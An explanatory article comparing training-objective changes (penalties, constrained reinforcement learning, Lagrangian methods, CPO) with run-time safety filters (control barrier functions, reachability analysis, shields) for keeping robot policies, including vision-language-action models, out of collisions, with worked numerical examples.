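# Correcting robot behaviour at inference time instead of changing the training objective

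## Robot policies, dangerous states and the two ways to intervene

Inference-time correction is a way to make a robot safer while it runs by altering its actions, or the computation that produces them, without changing its learned controller. The main alternative is to change the training objective, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, so that the robot learns safer behaviour. Engineers use both, sometimes on the same robot, to prevent events such as a collision with a person.

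Older robots ran separate programs for perception, planning and control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes a shift towards single neural networks that do all three. These networks have no line of code for keeping clear of a glass, so engineers can't fix that behaviour by editing code. It is still unclear whether correction at inference time can keep such a robot away from dangerous states, and how much it would reduce task performance.

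### From camera image to movement

For example, a robot arm may have to move a bowl to a plate with a glass standing between them. Someone types the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", and a camera takes a picture. Both go into a policy, the learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of arms doing similar tasks among obstacles, the picture is 256 by 256 pixels and an action has seven numbers. Three give the distance the hand should move, three give the angle it should turn, and one opens or closes the gripper.

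The *SafeDojo* policy outputs eight such actions at a time, called a chunk, and the arm carries out the whole chunk before the policy receives another picture. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulated arm at 20 actions a second. At that rate, eight actions take 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues call this interval between pictures a blind spot.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes in images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually consists of an image encoder, a large language model that combines the image with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the movement. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of each action a for an observation o and an instruction l. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine this distribution. OpenVLA, a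 widely used open model, has about seven billion weights.

Most VLA models learn robot skills through imitation learning. People steer robots through tasks, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrators' actions more probable, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o, l) over every recorded step. One large collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds roughly a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries actions itself and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Training then maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

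The glass appears in neither formula. An arm trained by imitation avoids it only to the extent that the demonstrators avoided similar objects in similar scenes. If no demonstration had a glass in that position, the policy faces distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations it was trained on and the current one. An arm trained with a reward for putting bowls on plates gets the same reward whether it avoids the glass or knocks it over, unless the fallen glass then gets in the way.

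### Failed states and doomed states

Roboticists use the word "failure" in two senses. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) points out that most research treats failure as not finishing the task. Safety research is concerned with the failure set, the states that must never occur. A bowl left on the table is only an unfinished task, but a smashed glass or contact with a hand belongs to the failure set.

To avoid the failure set, a robot has to act before it reaches the edge, so the danger of a state depends on speed and braking power as well as position. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres a second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 6 centimetres. If the glass is 4 centimetres ahead and there is no room to swerve, a collision is already certain. At half the speed, the arm would need only 1.6 centimetres to stop, and the same position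 would be harmless.

The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines the term in its title as a state from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot then follows. The same idea applies to failures other than collisions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, slowing down or turning the bag can no longer prevent a spill, even before any sweets reach the table.

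A safety mechanism has to keep the robot in the safe set, the states from which some available sequence of actions avoids failure forever. This requires some kind of prediction, because a mechanism that reacts only to visible failure acts too late. Outside the safe set, the robot can no longer avoid failure and can only affect how severe it is. *Failing Gracefully* deals with that case by estimating how severe the possible failures are and choosing actions that limit the damage.

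### Changing what the robot learns

The simplest way to account for the glass in training is a reward penalty. Engineers define a cost c that records safety violations, then train on r − λc instead of r, choosing the weight λ by hand. That weight can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 1 and a collision adds 1 to c. With λ at 0.3, a run that delivers the bowl and breaks the glass scores 0.7, while an arm that stays still scores 0. With λ at 2, the same run scores −1, so an arm that has not yet found a clean path does best by staying still.

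A cost constraint keeps reward and cost separate. Training maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a budget, a formulation known as a constrained Markov decision process. The designer chooses a tolerable amount of cost, which has a physical meaning, and the training procedure finds the weight on cost.

Training on preference data can use pairs of recorded attempts and make the behaviour in the better one more probable, without a formula for scoring behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a variant called APO that uses human interventions. When a person takes over from the robot, APO treats the person's corrections as desirable actions and the robot's actions just before the takeover as undesirable.

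Each of these methods produces new weights. Once the arm is at work, nothing extra has to run beside the policy.

### Correcting a frozen policy

The other approach uses a frozen policy, meaning a trained policy whose weights no longer change, and corrects its behaviour at inference time, while it is running on the robot. It can make these corrections at several points between the camera image and the motor command.

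The last place to intervene is the final action, just before it reaches the motors. Hu and colleagues built an add-on called AEGIS that estimates the position and shape of the most threatening obstacle and checks each action against it. If the action would bring the hand too close too fast, AEGIS replaces it with the most similar action that keeps clear of the obstacle. Otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged. AEGIS is a safety filter, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as an automated process that monitors the system and modifies a proposed action when it would lead to a catastrophic failure later.

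Correction can also work by choosing among candidate actions. Many policies give different actions for the same picture because they draw each action at random from the distribution π. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes V-GPS as a method that draws several actions from a frozen policy and ranks them with a separately trained scoring function. The chosen action can be no better than the best candidate, so if every candidate would move the bowl into the glass, ranking cannot prevent the collision.

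Some policies produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps, and this sampling process can also be used to correct the robot's behaviour. *PPGuide* (2026) trains a predictor of success and failure and uses its gradient, the direction in which the predicted outcome improves, to push the partly refined action away from predicted failure. Other methods leave the refinement unchanged and choose the starting noise. One of these, DSRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a small second policy to choose noise that leads the frozen policy to good actions.

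The activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between image and action, lie deepest inside the policy. *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) edits them in a frozen policy for small drones. A classifier monitors one layer of the network, and when that layer's activations resemble those that precede a crash, a second network replaces them. The remaining layers then compute an action from the altered numbers.

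*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) adds prompts and commands to the list. For instance, a user could reword the instruction to mention the glass and hope the policy responds.

These options differ in the access they require. Filtering the final action needs only the policy's output and some knowledge of the surroundings. Ranking needs several outputs for the same picture. Editing activations needs access to the network's hidden states, as *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges of its own method. Keeping the policy frozen can still require training other components. V-GPS needs a trained scoring function, *PPGuide* a predictor, and the drone method both a classifier and an editing network. AEGIS avoids this by using existing vision models.

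### An older division of the field

Safe reinforcement learning developed around a different distinction from the one between training time and inference time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field into methods that change the optimality criterion and methods that change the exploration process. The optimality criterion defines which policy counts as best, so changing it means changing the training objective. A designer might replace average return with the worst-case return, subtract a measure of risk, or impose constraints.

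Exploration is when the learner tries out actions while it gathers experience. Methods in this category give the learner prior knowledge or demonstrations, let a teacher advise it, or use a measure of risk to decide which actions it tries.

Safe exploration differs from inference-time correction in that the learner is still training, although a teacher's override can look exactly like a safety filter. In one method that the survey describes, a function checks every action the learner selects and substitutes the teacher's action for any that would end in catastrophe. In such schemes the learner carries out the teacher's action, collects the reward and updates its policy. The override protects the robot during this training. A run-time filter is applied after training, to protect the surroundings from the finished policy. García and Fernández observe that if only the finished policy has to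 be safe, the choice of exploration strategy matters little for safety.

Their categories also overlap, as they acknowledge, because changing the criterion changes exploration too. Sorting methods by when they intervene is simpler, because it depends only on whether the policy's weights change. Li and colleagues organise defences for VLA models on this basis, and *PPGuide* separates retraining from run-time guidance in much the same way. A robot that keeps learning in service would blur this distinction as well. The survey also warns that most teacher schemes judge risk from the current state alone, when it may already be too late to react, and this warning applies equally to run-time methods.

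### Why not simply retrain?

Hu and colleagues first object that retraining a large model takes a lot of computation and that safe demonstrations on real robots take a lot of labour. Examples of danger are even harder to collect, because each one puts the equipment at risk. *SafeDojo* trained its cost predictor on recorded simulation runs, 750 with a collision and 750 without for each group of four tasks, and used no unsafe data from a real robot.

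Das and colleagues point out that retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They add that learned policies tend to level off once their average performance is good, and give the example of going from 95% to 99.9%. If those are success rates, failures must fall from one in 20 to one in 1,000, and more training of the same kind may never achieve that. According to their paper, further retraining had not removed the remaining collisions of the drone policy they started from.

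Sometimes the user cannot retrain the model because the developer has not released its weights. Li and colleagues list RT-2, an influential early VLA model, as closed. The owner of a robot running such a model could still filter the robot's actions.

These arguments come largely from people who build run-time methods, and they vary in strength. Retraining now needs fewer computing resources because of techniques such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the network unchanged. The shortage of safety data affects both approaches. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the Skittles task learns to recognise spills from labelled examples of safe and unsafe states, so it also needs recorded failures. Closed weights are the strongest of the four arguments, because better training methods don't help a user who cannot train the model.

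### Three ways to count success

An arm that never moves never breaks a glass, so evaluations need more than one number. Suppose the arm attempts the bowl task ten times, with these results:

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | 3 | 4 |
| Task not done | 2 | 1 |

The task success rate is the share of trials in which the arm did the task, even if it hit something. The collision avoidance rate is the share without any collision, even if the arm didn't do the task. The safe success rate is the share in which the arm did the task and hit nothing. Here the three rates are seven in ten, five in ten and three in ten, respectively.

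The first two rates do not determine the safe success rate. With the 70% and the 50%, safe success could be anywhere between 20% and 50%. Hu and colleagues report task success and collision avoidance separately and let a trial continue after a collision, so some of their successes may include one. *SafeDojo* reports safe success in addition to those two rates. It acknowledges that its collision labels record only whether a collision happened, not its force or any near misses, so a light brush against the glass counts the same as a blow that shatters it.

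Rates of collision avoidance and task completion can differ widely. In one simulated *SafeDojo* task, placing a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, a policy with the AEGIS filter avoided every collision but never finished the task, while the same policy without the filter finished in 38% of trials. The opposite happened on a real arm that had to carry a bowl past a box. A policy called WoVR, trained without an explicit safety constraint, put the bowl on the plate in nine out of ten trials, but avoided touching the box in only four of those nine.

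## What a changed training objective can guarantee

Suppose a mobile robot can reach its goal by two routes. A shortcut earns an average reward of 10 per episode (one complete attempt at the task) but results in a crash in 1% of episodes. A detour earns 8 and never results in a crash. An engineer who changes the training objective has to decide how much risk to accept for the extra 2 points, and can express that decision as a penalty per crash or a limit on crashes.

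### A price per crash

With a fixed penalty p for each crash, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.01p and the detour is still worth 8. The detour scores better only if p is above 200, which is the difference in reward (2) divided by the difference in crash probability (0.01). Even with a penalty of 150, which is 15 times the reward for an episode, the best policy takes the shortcut every time.

On a real robot, nobody knows these two differences in advance, and a small change in the penalty can reverse the result. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe region. The robot earned a high reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was 1, and it never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

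*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses how large the penalty must be in deterministic systems, where an action in a given state always has the same result. It proves that if a robot outside the safe set always fails within a fixed number of steps, T, then above some finite penalty every optimal policy that starts in the safe set avoids failure and earns as much as any safe policy can. The required penalty grows in proportion to 1/γᵀ, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. With γ at 0.9, this factor is about 8 if T is 20 steps and about 38,000 if T is 100.

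For systems that involve chance, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula similar to the 2/0.01 above. The penalty is the range of possible rewards times the longest expected episode length, divided by a measure of how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. A policy that is optimal under a penalty larger than this has the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may still be above zero. Choosing an enormous penalty as a precaution may slow learning, as large penalties did in the paper's experiments.

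### A budget for crashes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets a limit on cost instead of a price:

maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, E is the expected value over episodes, cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the budget. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget.

In the example, count each crash as 1, ignore discounting and set the budget at 0.005 expected crashes per episode. A robot that takes the shortcut in a share q of episodes earns 8 + 2q on average and has 0.01q expected crashes per episode. The budget therefore limits q to 0.5. The best policy that meets the constraint takes the shortcut half the time, earns 9 on average and crashes in one of every 200 episodes on average, which is exactly the budget.

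Those crashes can happen even when training has worked, because the constraint applies to an average over episodes and permits failure in any single one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to CMDPs for this reason when a single failure would be catastrophic.

No fixed penalty makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. The shortcut is always best when the penalty is below 200, the detour is always best when it is above 200, and every mixture of the two scores the same at exactly 200. Massiani and colleagues show with a similar two-action example that some optimal policies exceed the budget even under the correct penalty.

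If the budget is zero, the robot must take the detour every time, and any penalty above 200 produces that behaviour. If every route carried some risk, however, no policy could meet a zero budget. Oh and colleagues treat problems that require a failure probability of exactly zero as a limiting case of the CMDP and develop separate theory for them.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the budget but enforces it through a price that changes during training. It combines reward and cost in one expression:

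L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Estimate the expected cost J_C and compare it with the budget d.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises when the policy is over budget and falls when the policy is under budget. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward crashes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

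Suppose η is 12,000 and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. At λ = 0 the robot always takes the shortcut, which puts its crash rate 0.005 over the limit, so λ rises by 60. The robot keeps taking the shortcut as λ rises through 120 and 180, then switches to the detour at 240. The crash rate is now zero, so λ falls back to 180 and the robot returns to the shortcut, and the two policies alternate from then on. Averaged over many rounds, the robot meets the limit and earns a reward of 9, but each policy either crashes at twice the permitted rate or never uses the shortcut. An engineer who stops training and freezes the latest weights gets one of those two policies.

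*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) found the same switching in a task where an agent must divide its time between regions. Its solution is to train a policy that takes λ as an additional input and to keep updating λ after deployment, so the behaviour responds to accumulated cost while the weights stay frozen. This guarantees the long-run average, but λ changes only after costs have occurred, so the update comes too late to prevent the crash that triggered it.

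Other methods try to damp the oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel add terms to the multiplier update that respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, much as a thermostat might reduce the heating before a room reaches the set temperature. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a quadratic penalty, but *CSPO* (2026) warns that these can also oscillate in deep reinforcement learning and often need tuning for each task.

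### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only once training has converged. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget as well. Each update selects the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that have a predicted cost within budget and behave much like the current policy. The predictions use data from the current policy, so they become unreliable for policies that behave very differently. CPO therefore considers only policies within a trust region, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and current policies' action probabilities is below a small number δ. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward.

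They prove that after an exact update from the current policy π to a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. This bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 times ε. If ε is only 0.01, the bound allows an expected cost of 14 above budget, which says nothing useful about a robot that can crash at most once per episode. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact update with approximations and sampled estimates.

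CPO worked much better in simulation than the bound suggests. It kept cost near the limit for a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, while a Lagrangian baseline often overshot or undershot. The four-legged robot trained with the baseline roughly met its constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the baseline's multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point-like robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

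### Limits on the worst episodes

A designer can tighten the constraint by replacing expected cost with a risk measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 1% level is the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes. *TRC* (2023) presents a trust-region method that constrains CVaR. The half-and-half policy crashes in 0.5% of episodes, so half of its worst 1% are crashes and its CVaR is 0.5. Limiting CVaR to 0.005 would allow the robot to take the shortcut only once in 200 episodes, so it would earn 8.01 and crash once in 20,000 episodes.

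A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) can limit the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes instead of the average over all episodes. If the cost is always 0 or 1, this has the same effect as dividing the budget for average cost by 100. CVaR is more useful when costs differ in size. Suppose one policy has 100 light collisions of cost 0.1 in 1,000 episodes, and another has ten severe collisions of cost 1, with at most one collision per episode. Both have an average cost of 0.01, but the average over the worst ten episodes is 0.1 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

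Training can also limit the total cost of each run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state that the policy receives, so the policy can become more careful as it approaches the budget. It also penalises runs that exceed the budget. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy gives zero probability to any run over budget, provided such a policy exists.

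Per-step limits prevent a robot from incurring all of its permitted cost in one dangerous moment. Some methods cap the expected cost at each time step, which is still an average over runs. Others set a limit for each state and use a neural network to output a Lagrange multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks can penalise safe areas near a hazard too heavily and make the multiplier less stable.

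### From the optimum to a trained network

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the main result behind the Lagrangian method. Each λ has a highest value of L that any policy can reach, and the smallest of these values across all λ equals the best reward available within the budget. In the example, the smallest value occurs at λ = 200, where every mixture of routes gives L = 9. The proof requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy must stay strictly below the budget. The detour does so when the budget is 0.005, but no policy can stay below a budget of zero, because costs are never negative.

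This theorem concerns the value of the optimum. It holds approximately for neural networks if they can represent almost any policy, and convergence also requires training to come close to the best policy for each λ. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks generally do not meet the first requirement, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot easily represent going left half the time and right half the time, since the mean would point between the two routes.

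Finite data add further errors. If each update uses 20 episodes, a robot that always takes the shortcut has no crashes in 82% of updates, and each of those updates lowers λ even though the policy is over budget. Once training is finished, it takes about 600 episodes in a row without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the policy's crash rate is below one in 200, and no number of crash-free episodes can show that the rate is zero.

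The expected cost also depends on the environment. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one and the shortcut crashes in 3% of attempts, the half-and-half policy's expected cost will be three times its budget. Training can require the constraint to hold across a range of possible dynamics, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the equality Paternain and colleagues proved can then fail.

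### Costs that miss the danger

All of these methods control only the cost that the designer wrote down. If that cost counts only contact with the glass, a policy can swing the bowl just above the glass at full speed, or hit a person's hand, and still have a cost of zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward.

Preference data may help here, because people may find it easier to say which of two attempts was safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a trained policy on 100 recordings labelled safe and 20 labelled unsafe. The average cost ended below the limit in 11 of 12 simulated tasks. On a running task, normalised cost fell from 8.01 to 0.15, where 1 is the limit, and reward fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Reward fell much further on a task with a rolling ball, from 0.95 to 0.41. However, the experiments used a numerical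 cost to label the recordings, so they do not show how well the method works with human judgements.

### Crashes during training

A learner usually discovers that the shortcut is dangerous by crashing. If each round of the Lagrangian example used 1,000 episodes, the robot would crash about 40 times before it first tried the detour. CPO reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a simulated car was trained to reach a goal among pillars. CPO caused more violations during training than a standard algorithm that had no cost constraint but ended each episode at the first violation. On a second task, driving around a circle, the standard algorithm caused more.

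Crashes in a simulator damage nothing, so engineers can accept them if the simulator is close enough to reality. Training on the physical robot needs some other protection during exploration.

### Planning around hazards

The main advantage of changing the objective is that the policy can learn to avoid a hazard long before reaching it. A crash lowers the score of every earlier decision that led to it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash 50 steps after a choice of route still contributes about 60% of its penalty to the score of that choice. Paternain and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world where the shortest path crossed an unsafe bridge and a longer path crossed a safe one. When required to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, the agent learned to take the longer path and still reached its goal.

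The finished policy also needs no separate hazard model while it runs. During training, a simulator can calculate the cost from exact object positions and contact forces that the robot cannot measure. After deployment, the robot still has to recognise the hazard in its camera image, and if it fails, no other component checks the action before the motors carry it out.

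## When a run-time filter can keep a robot out of danger

A safety filter uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict where each proposed action leads. In principle, it can keep a robot out of the failure set on every run, whereas a cost budget only limits the average cost across runs. It also works for any policy, however badly trained. But the robot must start in the safe set, the filter must act before the robot leaves it, and the model must cover everything the real robot and its surroundings can do.

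### The largest safe set

Let s be the state, meaning all the quantities that determine what can happen next, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and nearby objects. A designer can describe the failure set with a margin function g(s), which is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. For a robot driving towards a wall, g could be the distance to the wall.

A state with a positive margin may still be unsafe, as when the arm is too close to the glass to stop. A safe set Ω therefore has to exclude all failure states and also be controlled invariant, which means that from every state in Ω, some available action leads to another state in Ω:

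for every s in Ω, there is an action a such that f(s, a) is in Ω

Here f is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state. A robot that always chooses such an action stays in Ω forever, so a filter can ensure safety for all time by checking only the next step.

Some safe sets are too small to be useful. In a room where nothing else moves, the states in which the robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, but a filter that kept the robot in this set would never let it move. Larger safe sets allow more movement. The union of safe sets is also a safe set, because the robot can stay within whichever set it is already in. There is therefore one largest safe set, Ω*, which contains every state from which the robot can avoid failure.

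Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it leaves an action unchanged when that action keeps the robot in Ω* and otherwise replaces it with one that does. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a filter need not reduce the task reward a policy can eventually achieve. A filter based on a smaller safe set can be just as safe, but it overrides some harmless actions.

*The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), gives one proof that covers many kinds of filter. Each filter has a fallback policy and approves a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the fallback can keep the robot safe from its starting state, it can also do so from every later state, because at each step the filter either approves an action that preserves this ability or uses the fallback itself. The proof holds for any task policy, so distribution shift in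 a VLA model cannot break the guarantee unless the shift also affects the filter's own perception or model.

Filters can allow for uncertainty by requiring safety under every disturbance within stated bounds, such as any braking rate between two limits. They can instead require safety with a chosen probability, but the strength of that requirement depends on the period the probability covers. Some methods limit the probability of failure separately at each time step. At 20 steps a second, a limit of 0.01% per step would permit about seven failures an hour on average.

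### Braking in time

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and braking rate b, is 1 metre. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds after the command, the robot travels 0.2 metres before it starts to slow. The filter must therefore command braking while the wall is still at least 1.2 metres away.

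If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 1.53 metres to stop. A filter designed for the dry floor still doesn't brake until the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall. The robot has 1 metre left once the brakes respond, and its squared speed at the wall is 2² − 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 1, so it hits the wall at 1 metre per second. It had left the true safe set 33 centimetres before the filter intervened.

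A designer could assume the lower braking rate everywhere. This would prevent the collision on the wet floor, but on a dry floor the robot would start braking 33 centimetres earlier than necessary and lose some time on every approach.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) lets a filter slow the robot gradually instead of waiting for the last moment. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a version that applies throughout the set and that a computer can enforce in real time. In its simplest form, it requires that in every state some available action a satisfies

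ḣ(s, a) ≥ −αh(s)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall quickly when it is large but may not fall at all when it is zero.

Suppose a policy directly controls the velocity of a robot's hand, h is the distance to a glass, and α is 10 per second. The hand may approach at up to 1 metre a second when it is 10 centimetres away and 0.1 metres a second when it is 1 centimetre away. If the hand always moves at this speed limit, the distance decays as e^(−10t) and never reaches zero.

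At each step, the filter chooses the action that

minimises ‖a − a_task‖², subject to ḣ(s, a) ≥ −αh(s)

where a_task is the action that the policy proposed. For many robots, ḣ depends linearly on the action, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. Suppose the hand is 1 centimetre from the glass and the policy proposes moving towards it at 0.3 metres a second and sideways at 0.2. The smallest permitted change reduces the approach speed to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed alone.

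Making only the smallest change can also leave the robot stuck. If the glass is directly between the hand and the plate, and the policy outputs no sideways movement, the filter slows the hand almost to a halt while the policy keeps commanding it forwards. The title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) names a general form of this problem. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is a resting state that the system returns to after a small push, so a slight nudge may not free the robot.

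The permitted value of α depends on how often the filter runs. Hsu and colleagues show in their review that α times the interval between checks must be less than 1. At 20 checks a second and α = 10, a hand 1 centimetre from the glass can move at most 5 millimetres before the next check. With α = 30, it could move 15 millimetres and hit the glass. If the filter checked only once every 0.4 seconds, the time an arm might take to carry out a chunk of eight actions, α would have to be below 2.5.

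The robot's motors and brakes also limit what the filter can do. If h is the distance to the wall and α = 10, the approaching robot could keep driving at 2 metres a second until it was 20 centimetres away, although it needs 1 metre to stop. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to deal with this. One is an exponential CBF, which constrains acceleration as well as speed. Here it could keep the speed in metres per second below the distance in metres, so the robot would begin slowing 2 metres from the wall and never need to brake harder than it can.

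The other solution is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest margin the robot would have during that manoeuvre. For the wall, this gives h = x − v²/2b, where x is the distance to the wall. Suppose α is 5 per second, there is no delay and the robot is still moving at 2 metres a second when it reaches each of the following distances. From 1.4 metres away, the filter stops it from speeding up. At 1.1 metres, the filter requires it to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, and at 1 metre it requires full braking.

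The condition also helps the robot recover from small errors. If noise pushes the state slightly outside the set, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise again. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the dynamics. A designer can put the boundary a few centimetres from the glass, so that the robot can cross it slightly without touching the glass.

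All of this requires a valid h. The review by Hsu and colleagues calls finding one an open research problem, because existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complex robots.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis offers a general way to compute the largest safe set. It assigns each state a safety value V(s), the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

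V(s) = max over policies of the minimum of g(s₀), g(s₁), g(s₂), …, starting from s₀ = s

The largest safe set contains exactly the states where V is zero or positive. For the robot approaching the wall without a delay, V is x − v²/2b. At 2 metres a second and 1.5 metres from the wall, V is 0.5 metres. At the same speed and 0.8 metres from the wall, V is −0.2 metres, so the robot is outside the safe set even though it has not hit anything yet.

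Computing V directly would mean comparing every possible future. The safety Bellman equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in its simplest form, replaces this with a comparison between the present and the next step:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The smallest margin occurs either now or later, and the robot can influence only the later margins. Because the equation takes the minimum, a good result later can't make up for a collision now, as it can in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the corresponding equation adds up rewards.

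A robot moving along a row of cells towards a wall illustrates the computation. At each step, the robot can change its speed, measured in cells per step, by at most 1, and it then moves forwards at the new speed. Its margin g is the number of free cells before the wall and becomes negative if the robot runs into the wall. The computation starts by setting V equal to g in every state, so V is initially 2 for the state with two free cells and a speed of 3.

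In the first round, the best action is to slow to speed 2, which uses both free cells, so the value falls to 0. The value of the state with no free cells and speed 2 also falls in this round, to −1, because even speed 1 takes the robot into the wall. In the second round, that −1 passes back to the original state. Later rounds do not change it, so the robot will hit the wall whatever it does, even though two cells are still free.

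To allow for disturbances, the equation can treat them as an opponent. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs pioneered this kind of game in the 1950s and 1960s. The robot picks the action that makes V highest, and the opponent picks the disturbance w that makes it lowest:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the opponent can react instantly to the robot's choice, so the result covers the worst case. If braking can vary between 1.5 and 2 metres per second squared, the opponent always picks 1.5, and the robot must begin braking about 1.33 metres from the wall, ignoring any delay. The method is named after the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a differential equation that plays the same role when time is continuous.

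A filter can then approve any action that keeps V at zero or above in the next state, and otherwise substitute the action that maximises V. This interferes very little, but it can make the robot jerk near the boundary, where the policy may keep pushing forwards while the filter repeatedly brakes. Engineers call this chattering. If V is smooth enough, it can serve as a control barrier function, which makes the filter's intervention more gradual.

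### Shields for finite models

The row of cells has so few states that a computer can examine them all. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used finite models like this to build shields, which protect a learner during and after training. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language that can describe sequences of events. For example, a rule can require that a valve, once opened, stay open for at least three seconds.

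An algorithm then solves a game in which the environment makes a move and the robot responds. It finds the states from which the robot can obey the rule whatever the environment does. The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or correct a forbidden choice afterwards.

The model can leave out details that don't affect the rule, but it has to include everything relevant that the real system might do. If it rounds a speed of 2.4 cells per step down to 2, the shield may approve an action that leads to a collision.

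### Why exact reachability scales badly

The standard reachability method stores V at points on a grid. With 100 points for each variable, the grid for the robot approaching the wall has 10,000 values, because the robot's state consists of distance and speed. A system with six variables needs a trillion values, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A seven-joint arm has at least 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so it needs at least 10²⁸ values, and more if the grid includes the position of a glass.

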